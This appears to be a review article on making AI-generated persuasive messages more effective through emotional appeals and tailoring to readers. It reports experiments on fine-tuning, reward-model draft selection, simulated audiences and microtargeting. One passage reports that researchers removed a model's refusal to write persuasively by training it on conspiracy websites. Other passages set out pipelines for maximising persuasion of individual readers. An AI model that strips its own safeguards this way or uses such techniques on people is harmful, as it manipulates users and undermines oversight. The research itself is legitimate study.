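# Tuning AI-Generated Persuasion to Emotion and Existing Beliefs: Methods and Experimental Results

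## What is tuned, and how its effect is measured

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI system trained to produce text. Persuasion is the attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication, and people use language models to write persuasive texts such as advertisements, campaign messages, health advice and fundraising letters. A model can rewrite a text in seconds, so a sender can have one version that stirs a chosen emotion, or a separate version for every reader. Psychologists and advertisers tried both techniques with human writers for decades, and much of the vocabulary of current research comes from their work.

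Suppose a town council wants residents to back a levy of £40 a year per household to raise the river wall by a metre, and drafts three letters asking for the same amount. The neutral letter states that the river has twice come within 20 centimetres of the top in ten years, and that another metre would hold back the worst flood engineers expect in a century. The fear version argues for the levy by describing a breach at night, with water pouring into ground floors and families scrambling upstairs. The third version is for a resident who said in a survey that loyalty and tradition matter most to her. It describes the wall as something the town's grandparents built for their children, and the levy as this generation's turn to do the same.

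### Emotion in the text and fit with the reader

The fear letter contains an emotional appeal, which is content meant to persuade by making the reader feel something, and the council could send the same letter to everybody. The letter about grandparents is an example of tailoring, which means changing a message to fit facts about its reader. Papers also call this personalisation or microtargeting. A sender can use either method alone, or combine them by finding out what each resident fears most and writing about that. To find out which one persuaded readers, an experimenter has to vary them separately and hold the facts constant. If the frightening letter also says how many people drowned in the last flood, and the neutral one doesn't, that extra information alone might explain the difference in their effects.

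Fear in a text is also different from fear in a reader. The meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pools the results of earlier studies, uses the term "depicted fear" for this reason. Only 71 of its 248 samples measured whether people felt afraid. In those 71, the messages increased readers' fear by about one standard deviation on average. In the other samples, it is an assumption that the messages frightened readers.

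Fit needs dividing further by what the sender knows about the reader. Personality means stable traits, often the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Moral values are what a person treats as right and wrong, such as care for the vulnerable or respect for authority. Political identity is the party or camp a person belongs to, and senders often use it to guess at moral values, which can go badly. Prior attitude is what the person thought about the issue before seeing the message. Unlike the others, it concerns the wall itself, so a writer who knows it can answer the resident's actual objection (that £40 is too much for pensioners, say) or simply agree with her.

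### Why psychologists expected both to work

The best-known relevant theory is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. It describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, readers weigh the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as a likeable source, the number of arguments or their own mood. Which route they take depends on whether they have the motivation and ability to think the matter through. Emotion can act on either route, as a cue or as a reason to pay attention. A message's fit with the reader can too, since people read more carefully when a message touches something they care about. However, careful reading makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

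Theories of fear appeals disagree about how much fear is effective. The linear view holds that more fear motivates readers more and so persuades them more. The curvilinear view predicts that very frightening messages fail because readers turn away or dismiss them. Several theories add that a fear appeal needs an efficacy statement, which assures readers that the recommended action works and that they can take it. In the council example, this is the sentence saying that a metre is enough and that the levy will pay for it.

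The case for fit begins with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and remember evidence for what one already believes. Motivated reasoning is the related habit of holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence. If people reason in these ways, a message that starts from the reader's own premises should meet fewer counterarguments. Moral reframing applies this idea by arguing for a position in terms of the moral values the reader already holds. American researchers have mostly tried it across party lines, for instance by presenting environmental protection to conservatives as a matter of purity or patriotism.

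Personality matching comes from the "functional" theories of the 1950s, according to which people keep an attitude because it serves some purpose for them. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) gives self-monitoring as an example. High self-monitors care a great deal about their social relationships and respond more to appeals to social norms, while low self-monitors respond more to claims about a product's quality.

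None of these theories settles whether such tuning counts as manipulation, meaning persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning.

### Three kinds of outcome

Researchers measure success in three ways. The cheapest is perceived persuasiveness, where people read the message and say how persuasive it is. The second is attitude change, the shift in agreement with a statement such as "The town should raise the wall", usually in points on a 0 to 100 scale. Researchers compare this shift with that of a control group that read nothing or read about something else, because answers also change when people reconsider a question they are asked twice or react to the news. The third is action, such as signing a petition, donating or getting a vaccine, which researchers either observe or ask about afterwards.

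Dillard and colleagues (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between ratings and attitudes after correcting for measurement error. Ratings therefore account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes. This is weaker evidence than it seems for using ratings to choose between two letters. A resident who already wanted the wall will probably praise the letter and also score high on support, which produces a correlation even if the letter changed nothing. The correlation compares readers with one another, but the council needs to know which letter changes residents' attitudes more.

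People can fail to act on their attitudes because acting takes time and money, or because they forget. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals had stronger effects on attitudes and on how people processed information than on intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a flipchart about tetanus led to the same vaccine uptake with or without a fear appeal.

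Emotional appeals can also affect behaviour more than attitudes. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion*, which covers 55 studies and 6,805 people, found a weak effect of anger on behaviour (a correlation of .15) and no reliable effect on attitudes or intentions. Perhaps anger mostly prompts action from people who already agree. The behavioural result only just reached statistical significance (p = .04), so it is weak evidence. Anger was more effective when the message had strong arguments and an efficacy statement, and when the anger was relevant to the issue.

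Sharing a post is another action that studies measure. Brady and colleagues (2025) combined 27 studies of social media and found that each additional moral-emotional word in a message was associated with 12% more sharing. This is good evidence about how far a message spreads, but it doesn't show whether the message changed recipients' minds, since people may well share what they already believe.

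### What counts as the effect of tailoring

If support for the levy averages 50 points in the control group, 56 among residents who read a good generic letter and 56.5 among those who read a tailored one, then the generic letter moved opinion by 6 points and the tailored letter by 6.5. The tailoring effect is the difference, 0.5 points. A headline that "tailored messages shift opinion by 6.5 points" would be accurate, but the council would need the 0.5-point figure to judge whether collecting data on its residents was worth the trouble.

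The measured effect of a fitting message depends heavily on the message it is compared with. Many experiments compare it with one that clashes with the reader, such as an appeal to tradition sent to someone who dislikes tradition. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, point out that such studies mix the benefit of a match with the harm of a mismatch. Their own two experiments on American adults showed that a mismatch can reduce persuasion. A sender who would never have sent the clashing message gains nothing by avoiding that harm.

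### Effects found before language models

Fear is one of the more studied emotions. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles with 27,372 participants and found that fear had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one (0.43 against 0.21), and they identified no circumstances in which fear backfired. High fear did no better than moderate fear (d = −0.05), which supports neither the linear view, that more fear persuades more, nor the curvilinear view, that moderate fear persuades most. However, that comparison used only 21 samples, and its confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so there could be a real difference in either direction.

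The earlier *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). Both meta-analyses therefore support including an efficacy statement, but they disagree about whether fear has an effect on its own. Both have weaknesses on this question, because Peters and colleagues had very few studies and many of the samples in the larger meta-analysis recorded only attitudes or intentions.

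Emotional appeals in general have only a small advantage over factual ones. In *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, Ng, See and Cheung compared the two across 133 samples from 22 countries and found that emotional appeals were more persuasive by 0.105 standard deviations. Nearly all of that advantage came from more collectivistic societies, where the difference was 0.193. It was about zero (−0.033) in individualistic societies, which matters because so much persuasion research takes place in the United States.

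Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues analyzed 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. Matching a message to people's motives (their goals, needs and values) improved persuasion by r = .20 on average, where r is a correlation running from −1 to 1. The advantage was .30 over messages that conflicted with the reader's motives and .17 over generic messages. Only the comparison with generic messages measures the effect of tailoring. The average effect also varied with how researchers knew the motive. It was .22 when they induced it, for instance by priming people to think about duty, .17 when they measured it, and .14 when they inferred it from something like nationality. Outside experiments, senders can usually only measure or infer motives. Tailoring to demographics or to beliefs about risk has generally had smaller effects, averaging below .10 in earlier meta-analyses.

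Moral reframing has a shakier record. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, ran three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people and found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Messages built on a reader's measured top value helped modestly across the political spectrum. Guessing the value wrongly backfired among moderates and conservatives. That may be part of why reframing by party disappoints: in FORRT's replication record for *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an earlier study of patriotic environmental appeals, the one entry is a failed preregistered replication by Voit and colleagues (2026). (A study is preregistered when its authors fix the hypotheses and analysis in public before collecting data.)

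The table converts the main averages to one scale, assuming that answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. The conversion is rough because the meta-analyses also include intentions and behaviour.

| Comparison | Average effect | Approximate points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear appeal against a milder message or none (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | d = 0.29 | 4.4 |
| Emotional against factual appeal (Ng and colleagues) | d = 0.105 | 1.6 |
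| Matched against generic message (Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues) | r = .17 | 5.2 |
| Matched against conflicting message (Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues) | r = .30 | 9.4 |

Effects vary widely around these averages. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. For motivational matching it runs from r = −.38 to .66, and for emotional against factual appeals from −0.66 to 0.87 standard deviations. A particular tuned message may easily do worse than the plain one. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found the same pattern across meta-analyses of many kinds of message design. The typical average was about r = .10, or 3 points on the scale above, and the prediction intervals included negative values even under several specified conditions that should have made the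 technique work.

### How many readers a study needs

Small effects need large experiments. For the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people in each of two groups is about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{SD}{\text{difference}}\right)^2 \approx 16 \left(\frac{SD}{\text{difference}}\right)^2$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the cut-offs on the normal curve that correspond to those two standards. With a standard deviation of 15, showing that the generic letter's 6 points are real takes 100 people per group. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes 400. Detecting the tailoring effect of 0.5 points takes 14,400, because the required number grows with the square of the ratio: a difference twelve times smaller than 6 needs 144 times as many people.

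An experiment with a few hundred readers can show convincingly that a tailored message persuades but have almost no power to show that the tailoring helped. With 400 readers per group, the margin of error on the difference between two letters is about 2 points. A null result is consistent with tailoring having no effect, but also with it adding a quarter to the generic letter's effect. If tailoring actually adds 0.5 points, the study has roughly an 8% chance of finding a significant effect, and a significant estimate must exceed 2 points, at least four times the true effect. Small studies of tailoring will therefore tend to exaggerate its effect when journals prefer significant results.

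Researchers can reduce the required sample size by measuring people's attitudes before they read and adjusting for them. If attitudes before and after reading correlate at .8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and the required sample falls from 14,400 to about 5,200 per group.

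## How researchers tune the text, and what the text then contains

Methods for tuning a text with a language model range from a one-line instruction, which anyone with a chatbot can give, to training on tens of thousands of recorded conversations.

### Instructions, rewrites and profiles

The simplest method is to name the trait, emotion or strategy in the instruction. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method in three experiments where UK adults discussed politics with 19 models. Each conversation was randomly assigned one of eight strategies: presenting facts, listening before arguing (deep canvassing), telling stories, pointing out that other people agree, moral reframing, borrowing the rhetoric of parliamentary debates, mixing all of these, or just being as persuasive as possible.

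Such an instruction changes the content as well as the style. Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims on average when instructed to present facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. A comparison between a "factual" and a "moral" conversation is therefore partly a comparison of different amounts of information.

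Rewriting deals with this problem by asking the model to change only the tone of a finished argument, as experimenters have done to make fallacious arguments more emotional. The council could give a model its neutral letter and ask for a frightening version that keeps the 20 centimetres and the £40. Models don't always comply, so someone has to check that the facts stayed the same and that the tone changed. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, prepared five versions of a social media post about leaving a job, from a flat announcement to one with capitals and exclamation marks, and had a language model rate each version before they used it. Emotional intensity rose from 1.8 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of how positive the posts were differed by only 0.7, so the versions differed mainly in intensity, as intended.

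To tailor text by instruction, researchers give the model facts about the reader. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave it the reader's prior attitude on a 0 to 100 scale and the reader's explanation of that attitude. In the later experiments, they added the reader's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the attitude and rating of the issue's importance. The explanation is probably the most useful of these to a writer, because it often contains the reader's main objection.

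### Fine-tuning on conversations that worked

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples so that it learns to write like them. To use it for persuasion, researchers must first decide which past conversations persuaded readers. A high level of support at the end is a poor measure of this, because some readers agreed from the start.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore dropped the conversations of the six least persuasive models and predicted each remaining reader's final attitude from the issue, the reader's prior attitude and personal characteristics. For training, they kept the quarter of conversations in which readers' final attitudes most exceeded the prediction. About half of these 9,270 conversations included a reader profile.

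Many of the selected conversations scored well partly by chance. For example, if the true effects of conversations vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance and unmeasured differences between readers add variation with a standard deviation of 15, the top quarter will average about 19 points above the prediction. Less than 1 of those points will come from the conversations themselves, so even a model that imitates them perfectly will gain very little. This may be part of why fine-tuning produced no significant gain in persuasion in these experiments.

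### Sending the reply that scores highest

The most elaborate of these methods leaves the writing model as it is and chooses among its drafts. It needs a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how far a reply will move the reader's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues built and used theirs as follows:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations, with the reader's attitude before and after each one.
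2. They cut every conversation into partial ones: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also had to predict the reader's next message, whether the reader would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the reader would rate the conversation. These extra tasks were there to stop it from memorising quirks of the data.
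4. In a new conversation, the writing model drafted 12 replies to each message from the reader (20 in the last experiment).
5. The reward model scored every draft.
6. The system sent the draft with the highest score, discarded the rest and returned to step 4 when the reader answered.

Reinforcement learning, which developers have applied to advertisements with clicks as the reward, differs in that it changes the writing model itself.

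How much selection can gain depends on how different the drafts are. If their true effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The scorer can't identify the best one reliably, so the expected gain is roughly

$$\text{gain} \approx 1.63 \times \rho \times \sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects and ρ is the correlation between those effects and the scores. The table works this out for a model that drafts 12 answers to the resident who is worried about pensioners.

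| Spread of the drafts' effects (SD) | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.3 points | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

If all 12 drafts make the same argument about a pensioner discount in slightly different words, choosing the best one gains less than a point, even with a perfect scorer. Writing 20 drafts instead of 12 only raises the multiplier from 1.63 to 1.87.

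The reward model's predictions need to correlate with outcomes among drafts for the same reader. A model could predict outcomes well across conversations by identifying which readers are easy to persuade, but that doesn't help in step 5, where every draft is for the same person. The training data also record only the reply each reader received, not how the same reader would have reacted to a different one.

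Selection helped open models more than commercial ones in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent answers, which leaves less variation to select from. The claim counts fit this explanation, since selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models, and only 0.32 for the commercial models in the last experiment.

### An experiment on successive training stages

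*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested what each stage of training adds. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which made it comply. In the second stage, they fine-tuned it on arguments from a persuasion dataset published by the AI company Anthropic.

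The third stage was preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one better than the other. Each pair here consisted of two arguments for the same claim, where one had moved readers clearly more in Anthropic's data. The training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to the winning argument y_w or the losing argument y_l, and π₀ is the same probability before this stage. The model therefore learns to favour winners over losers by a fixed margin, which τ sets.

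The experimenters randomly assigned 835 American adults to five groups. One group read neutral texts. The other four read texts written by GPT-4 or by the model after its first, second or third stage. These texts were tailored to the reader's demographics, politics and a personal value the reader had described. All participants read texts on ten political issues and stated their agreement before and after each text.

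| Group | Readers | Mean attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 |
| With persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| With preference optimisation as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning increased attitude change by d = 0.30 over conspiracy training alone (p = .006), while preference optimisation, the third stage, added only d = 0.03. The margin of error on the second figure is about 0.21 with groups of this size, so preference optimisation could still provide a useful gain. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so they gave the model little new to learn from.

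The success of fine-tuning here doesn't really conflict with its failure in the larger study. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a conversation and argue on request. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the gain over a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, which is much easier to improve.

Tailored GPT-4 texts moved readers no more than neutral texts did. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of tailoring, because no one read a generic persuasive text. The effect of training also depended on prior attitude. Unlike the averages in the table, a follow-up regression puts GPT-4 above neutral text at low, middle and high levels of prior agreement. The experiment was not preregistered, so its ranking of the five groups needs replication.

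Training data can come from social media instead of surveys. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a project in which Singh and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs that were by the same author and close in time and meaning, but where one tweet got far more likes. They found 1.57 million pairs. By the project's own measures, a small model trained on explanations of the differences was better than GPT-4 at making texts more persuasive. Likes are easy to collect but, as with shares, many may come from people who already agreed.

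### Simulated audiences

Testing messages on people is slow and expensive, so researchers also test them on simulated readers. They describe a person to a language model, for instance by age, education and political party, and ask it to answer as that person would. A sender can use the answers to discard weak drafts before paying for an experiment with human participants, and a researcher can have a simulated person play the user in a conversation.

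The argument for using models to simulate people is that they can often predict the direction of an effect. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on simulated respondents. Argyle and colleagues used them to reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys, but Bisbee and colleagues found that they can misrepresent how much people differ, both in the population and within subgroups.

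The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave several models a description of each participant in a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be, and had the models answer in that person's place. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied from model to model, as did which people responded more strongly (the moderation patterns). That is a serious weakness for work on tailoring, which depends on different people responding differently.

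Researchers can check model outputs against real behaviour using data from the news site Upworthy, which tested several headlines per story on its visitors. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reviews one study in which raw model outputs recovered 39% of the effect in the Upworthy data, and another in which simulated readers overstated the effects of rewritten headlines. Because the errors go in both directions, no single correction factor can fix them. Simulated customers also expressed only half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy, so rehearsing a campaign on them will probably produce too few objections.

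Researchers often validate a simulation by correlating simulated effects with real ones, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists message framing among the topics checked this way. Correlation can show whether the simulation ranks messages correctly, but not whether it predicts the size of their effects. If three letters actually move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulation predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect even though each prediction is four times too large. The council could use this simulation to pick a letter, but not to decide whether the best one would change opinion enough to justify the cost of mailing it.

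### Appeals that models use unprompted

Models also use persuasive techniques without being asked to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users who wanted information or advice, with opening questions from four Reddit forums. A language model then labelled the techniques in each reply, using a list of 40. All but three of the 7,657 labelled replies contained at least one technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of them and framing in 34.3%.

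The topic made a much larger difference than the user's manner, such as arguing or venting. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Alibaba's Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions more than the other models did, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence.

Only 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts contained any technique, and only 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People appealed to negative emotions more often than the models, by 10.3 percentage points, and more often cited the experience of ordinary people. Earlier studies that Poungpeth and colleagues cite found partly similar results. Timm and colleagues (2025) found more appeals to logic in models' persuasion and more expressions of support and trust in people's. Carrasco-Farre (2024) found that models used more moral language and more complex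 grammar than human writers. So models use plenty of moral language and encouragement, but less anger, fear and personal testimony than people do.

An explicit instruction to persuade made the replies more one-sided. Framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies.

Some of the gap between models and people comes from the method. Models tend to write long replies, which have more room for techniques than a short comment. Almost every reply also contains at least one technique on the list, so the list must count a good deal of ordinary explanation as persuasion. The human annotators who set the standard agreed well overall (a kappa of .847, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well when every technique was given equal weight (.597), so the figures for rare techniques are less reliable. Poungpeth and colleagues also note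 that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades. No readers took part, so the study could not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Moral language in generated attacks

In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) had three models write attacks on 972 press releases from ten American agencies, mostly in defence and intelligence. Each model applied 23 techniques to each release, writing both a statement and a social media post for each technique, for a total of 134,136 attacks. The researchers then counted words that a standard dictionary assigns to five moral values.

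In GPT-4's attacks, 32% of the moral words concerned care, 26% authority, 26% loyalty, 12% fairness and 4% purity. Google's Gemma 2 also favoured care, and Meta's Llama 3.1 favoured loyalty. The instruction could change these proportions. When GPT-4 was told to appeal to authority, the share of authority words rose to 42%.

These shares don't show a model's moral strategy, because texts about defence agencies will contain many words about protection whoever writes them. Separating the effect of the subject from that of the writer would require the same count for the press releases. Kao and colleagues also counted only words for virtues, but an attack may make its moral case mostly with words for vices, such as "betray" or "harm". Oddly, GPT-4's overtly patriotic attacks scored highest on care, with loyalty well behind, which suggests that the dictionary misses some of what a human reader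 would notice.

### Emotion when models pass text on

A text may go through several models before anyone reads it, for example when one drafts a letter, another summarises it and a third adapts it for a website. Ghafouri and Ferrara simulated this with chains of 100 steps. At each step, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and passed on the important parts. They ran 100 chains for each text, and a language model judged the results.

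Strong emotion faded most. On the seven-point scale, the most intense post about leaving a job fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, which put it below a post that had started out mild. A second set of posts each expressed a single emotion. Anger, anxiety and joy were usually still recognisable after 100 steps, but disgust remained in only 4% of chains and had turned into hope in 61%.

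Anger and anxiety changed most when the model had to present the text to a human reader. That step alone reduced the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious from 96% to 27%, and most of the others became hopeful. For angry posts, the share that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%. For the council, this means a fear letter could become optimistic if someone asks a model to tidy it up for residents. However, the evidence comes from one model and a handful of posts, and an instruction to preserve the tone might prevent much of the change.

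Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed original and relayed texts to people, with about 200 readers for each kind of content. Readers found the relayed emotional posts less genuine, and the rating for the intense one dropped from 6.02 to 4.74 on a seven-point scale. A news article about a library renovation lost about two thirds of its details along the chain, and people who read the relayed version could answer far fewer factual questions than those who read the original. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for the renovation, although a sample of 200 could easily miss a small difference.

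## Single-message experiments on fit with personality, values and politics

Early in 2024, two research teams reported that language models could make messages more persuasive by matching them to the reader's personality. In June of that year, a much larger experiment found that GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. In all of these experiments, people read the messages once and did not interact with the AI. The teams measured different outcomes and compared their tailored messages with different alternatives, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

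### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total. They usually gave GPT-3 or ChatGPT a single trait and asked for a short text that would suit someone who had it. In the first sub-study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and indicated which was more effective. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, people's preference for the extravert advertisement was 0.40 standard deviations stronger (a standardised slope of β = 0.40). Openness and conscientiousness had similar slopes (0.36 and 0.29), but agreeableness had no significant effect. A repeat with 471 people found the same pattern, with smaller slopes of 0.16 to 0.29 for the three traits with significant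 effects.

Matching messages to people's values gave mixed results. When 192 people divided 100 points among five speeches on climate change, those who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the speech built on that value. The speeches built on care and purity showed no such pattern. Matching messages about exercise to whether people mainly pursue gains or avoid losses had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

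In a stricter, preregistered sub-study, each of 320 people saw only one version of a message on each topic. They still rated matching messages as more effective (β = 0.25 for the phone and 0.23 for climate speeches), but matching had no reliable effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician (β = 0.04 and 0.08). In an earlier sub-study, where the same people saw several versions, participants would pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert advertisement for each additional standard deviation of extraversion.

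Only the last sub-study included a generic message. In it, Matz and colleagues went back to 297 people whose personality they had already measured, and had ChatGPT write each of them advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, based on the person's most extreme trait. Counting only the first advertisement each person saw, tailoring raised the Rome advertisement's rating by 0.43 points out of 7 and the price people would pay by $117, on a scale up to $2,000. The gains for sneakers, 0.17 points and $5, were not significant.

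Across all the sub-studies, 20 of 33 effects were significant. Most of the 33 come from comparing a matching message with one written for a different kind of person, so they don't measure the tailoring effect. Many also aren't independent, because they come from the same people answering several questions.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied political advertisements and one trait, openness to experience. They used a language model to score how strongly each advertisement would appeal to open people, and defined the mismatch between reader *i* and advertisement *j* as

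$$\text{mismatch}_{ij} = \left|\,z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)\,\right|$$

where z is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Two of their four studies, with 440 and 804 British participants, used real Facebook advertisements. Each unit of mismatch lowered rated persuasiveness by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The other two studies had about 800 participants each and used advertisements that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness. The effect of mismatch was only 0.01 for GPT-3 (p = .057) and 0.03 for ChatGPT (p < .001). GPT-3 may have failed because it barely followed the instruction: its high- and low-openness versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations in predicted appeal, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT.

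Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when a message reaches many people. In their simulation of 100,000 readers, removing a typical mismatch brought another 2,490 above the midpoint of the rating scale, and they count these readers as persuaded. But a reader whose rating of an advertisement rises from 2.9 to 3.1 hasn't necessarily changed their opinion of the party behind it or how they will vote.

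The rating advantage has held up in later work, at least for advertisements written by people. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found it in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025). They recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, so the average voter would probably show a smaller effect.

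For consumer products, the result depends on the trait. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked GPT-3.5 for one-line phone advertisements aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism, and showed them to Americans in a survey of 400 people. After the openness advertisement, readers high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 among other readers. After the neuroticism advertisement, readers high in neuroticism gave lower ratings than other readers (3.77 against 4.15), but the difference was not significant. Advertisements by human writers produced much the same pattern. Because this design compares different people reading the same advertisement, the openness result could also arise if open people like new phones more.

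### Political messages written from a profile

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured attitudes instead of ratings. They randomly assigned 8,587 American adults to four groups. The control group read nothing, and a second group read a generic GPT-4 argument of about 200 words supporting one of four policy positions.

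For the accurately tailored group, GPT-4 received one to nine facts about each reader, drawn at random from age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The last group read messages tailored to false facts. Everyone then answered five questions about the policy. The table gives each group's support in percentage points above the control group's.

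| Issue | Generic | Accurately tailored | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .226). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 0.9 points. Tailoring may therefore have made messages less persuasive, and it is unlikely to have added as much as a point. Generic messages did significantly better on China and NATO. No message worked on renewable energy, probably because support was already very high.

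Giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference to attitude change. Each additional fact was associated with 0.13 points more change (p = .20), and no fact was significantly more useful than another. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but this could be a chance finding because the researchers compared subgroups on several characteristics.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues got a similar result on other issues in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Their two preregistered experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 American participants, concerned immigration and the place of political views in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against each reader's initial position, or for one side if the reader started out neutral. It wrote either a generic message or one tailored to the reader's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation,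 education, location, party and ideology. Two more groups had short conversations with the model, and the control groups read or chatted about board games.

The AI treatments moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, except for a conversation about immigration that had no significant effect. In that conversation, the model used motivational interviewing, a technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Tailored and generic messages had about the same effect. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. They could therefore have missed a tailoring effect of 1 point, which would have made tailored messages at least a quarter more effective than generic ones.

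### The reply that the question is "when", not "if"

Teeny and Matz, who both worked on the seven sub-studies, replied to Hackenburg and Margetts in a 2024 letter titled *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. They argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough and that simple demographic facts cannot replace rich psychological information, which would make the null result unsurprising.

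Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their experiment didn't rule out effective tailoring. They had already written that future models or other methods might do better. But they called the argument about demographics puzzling, because party, age, race and gender strongly influence political attitudes. Campaigns can also get this information, but they rarely know a voter's personality test score.

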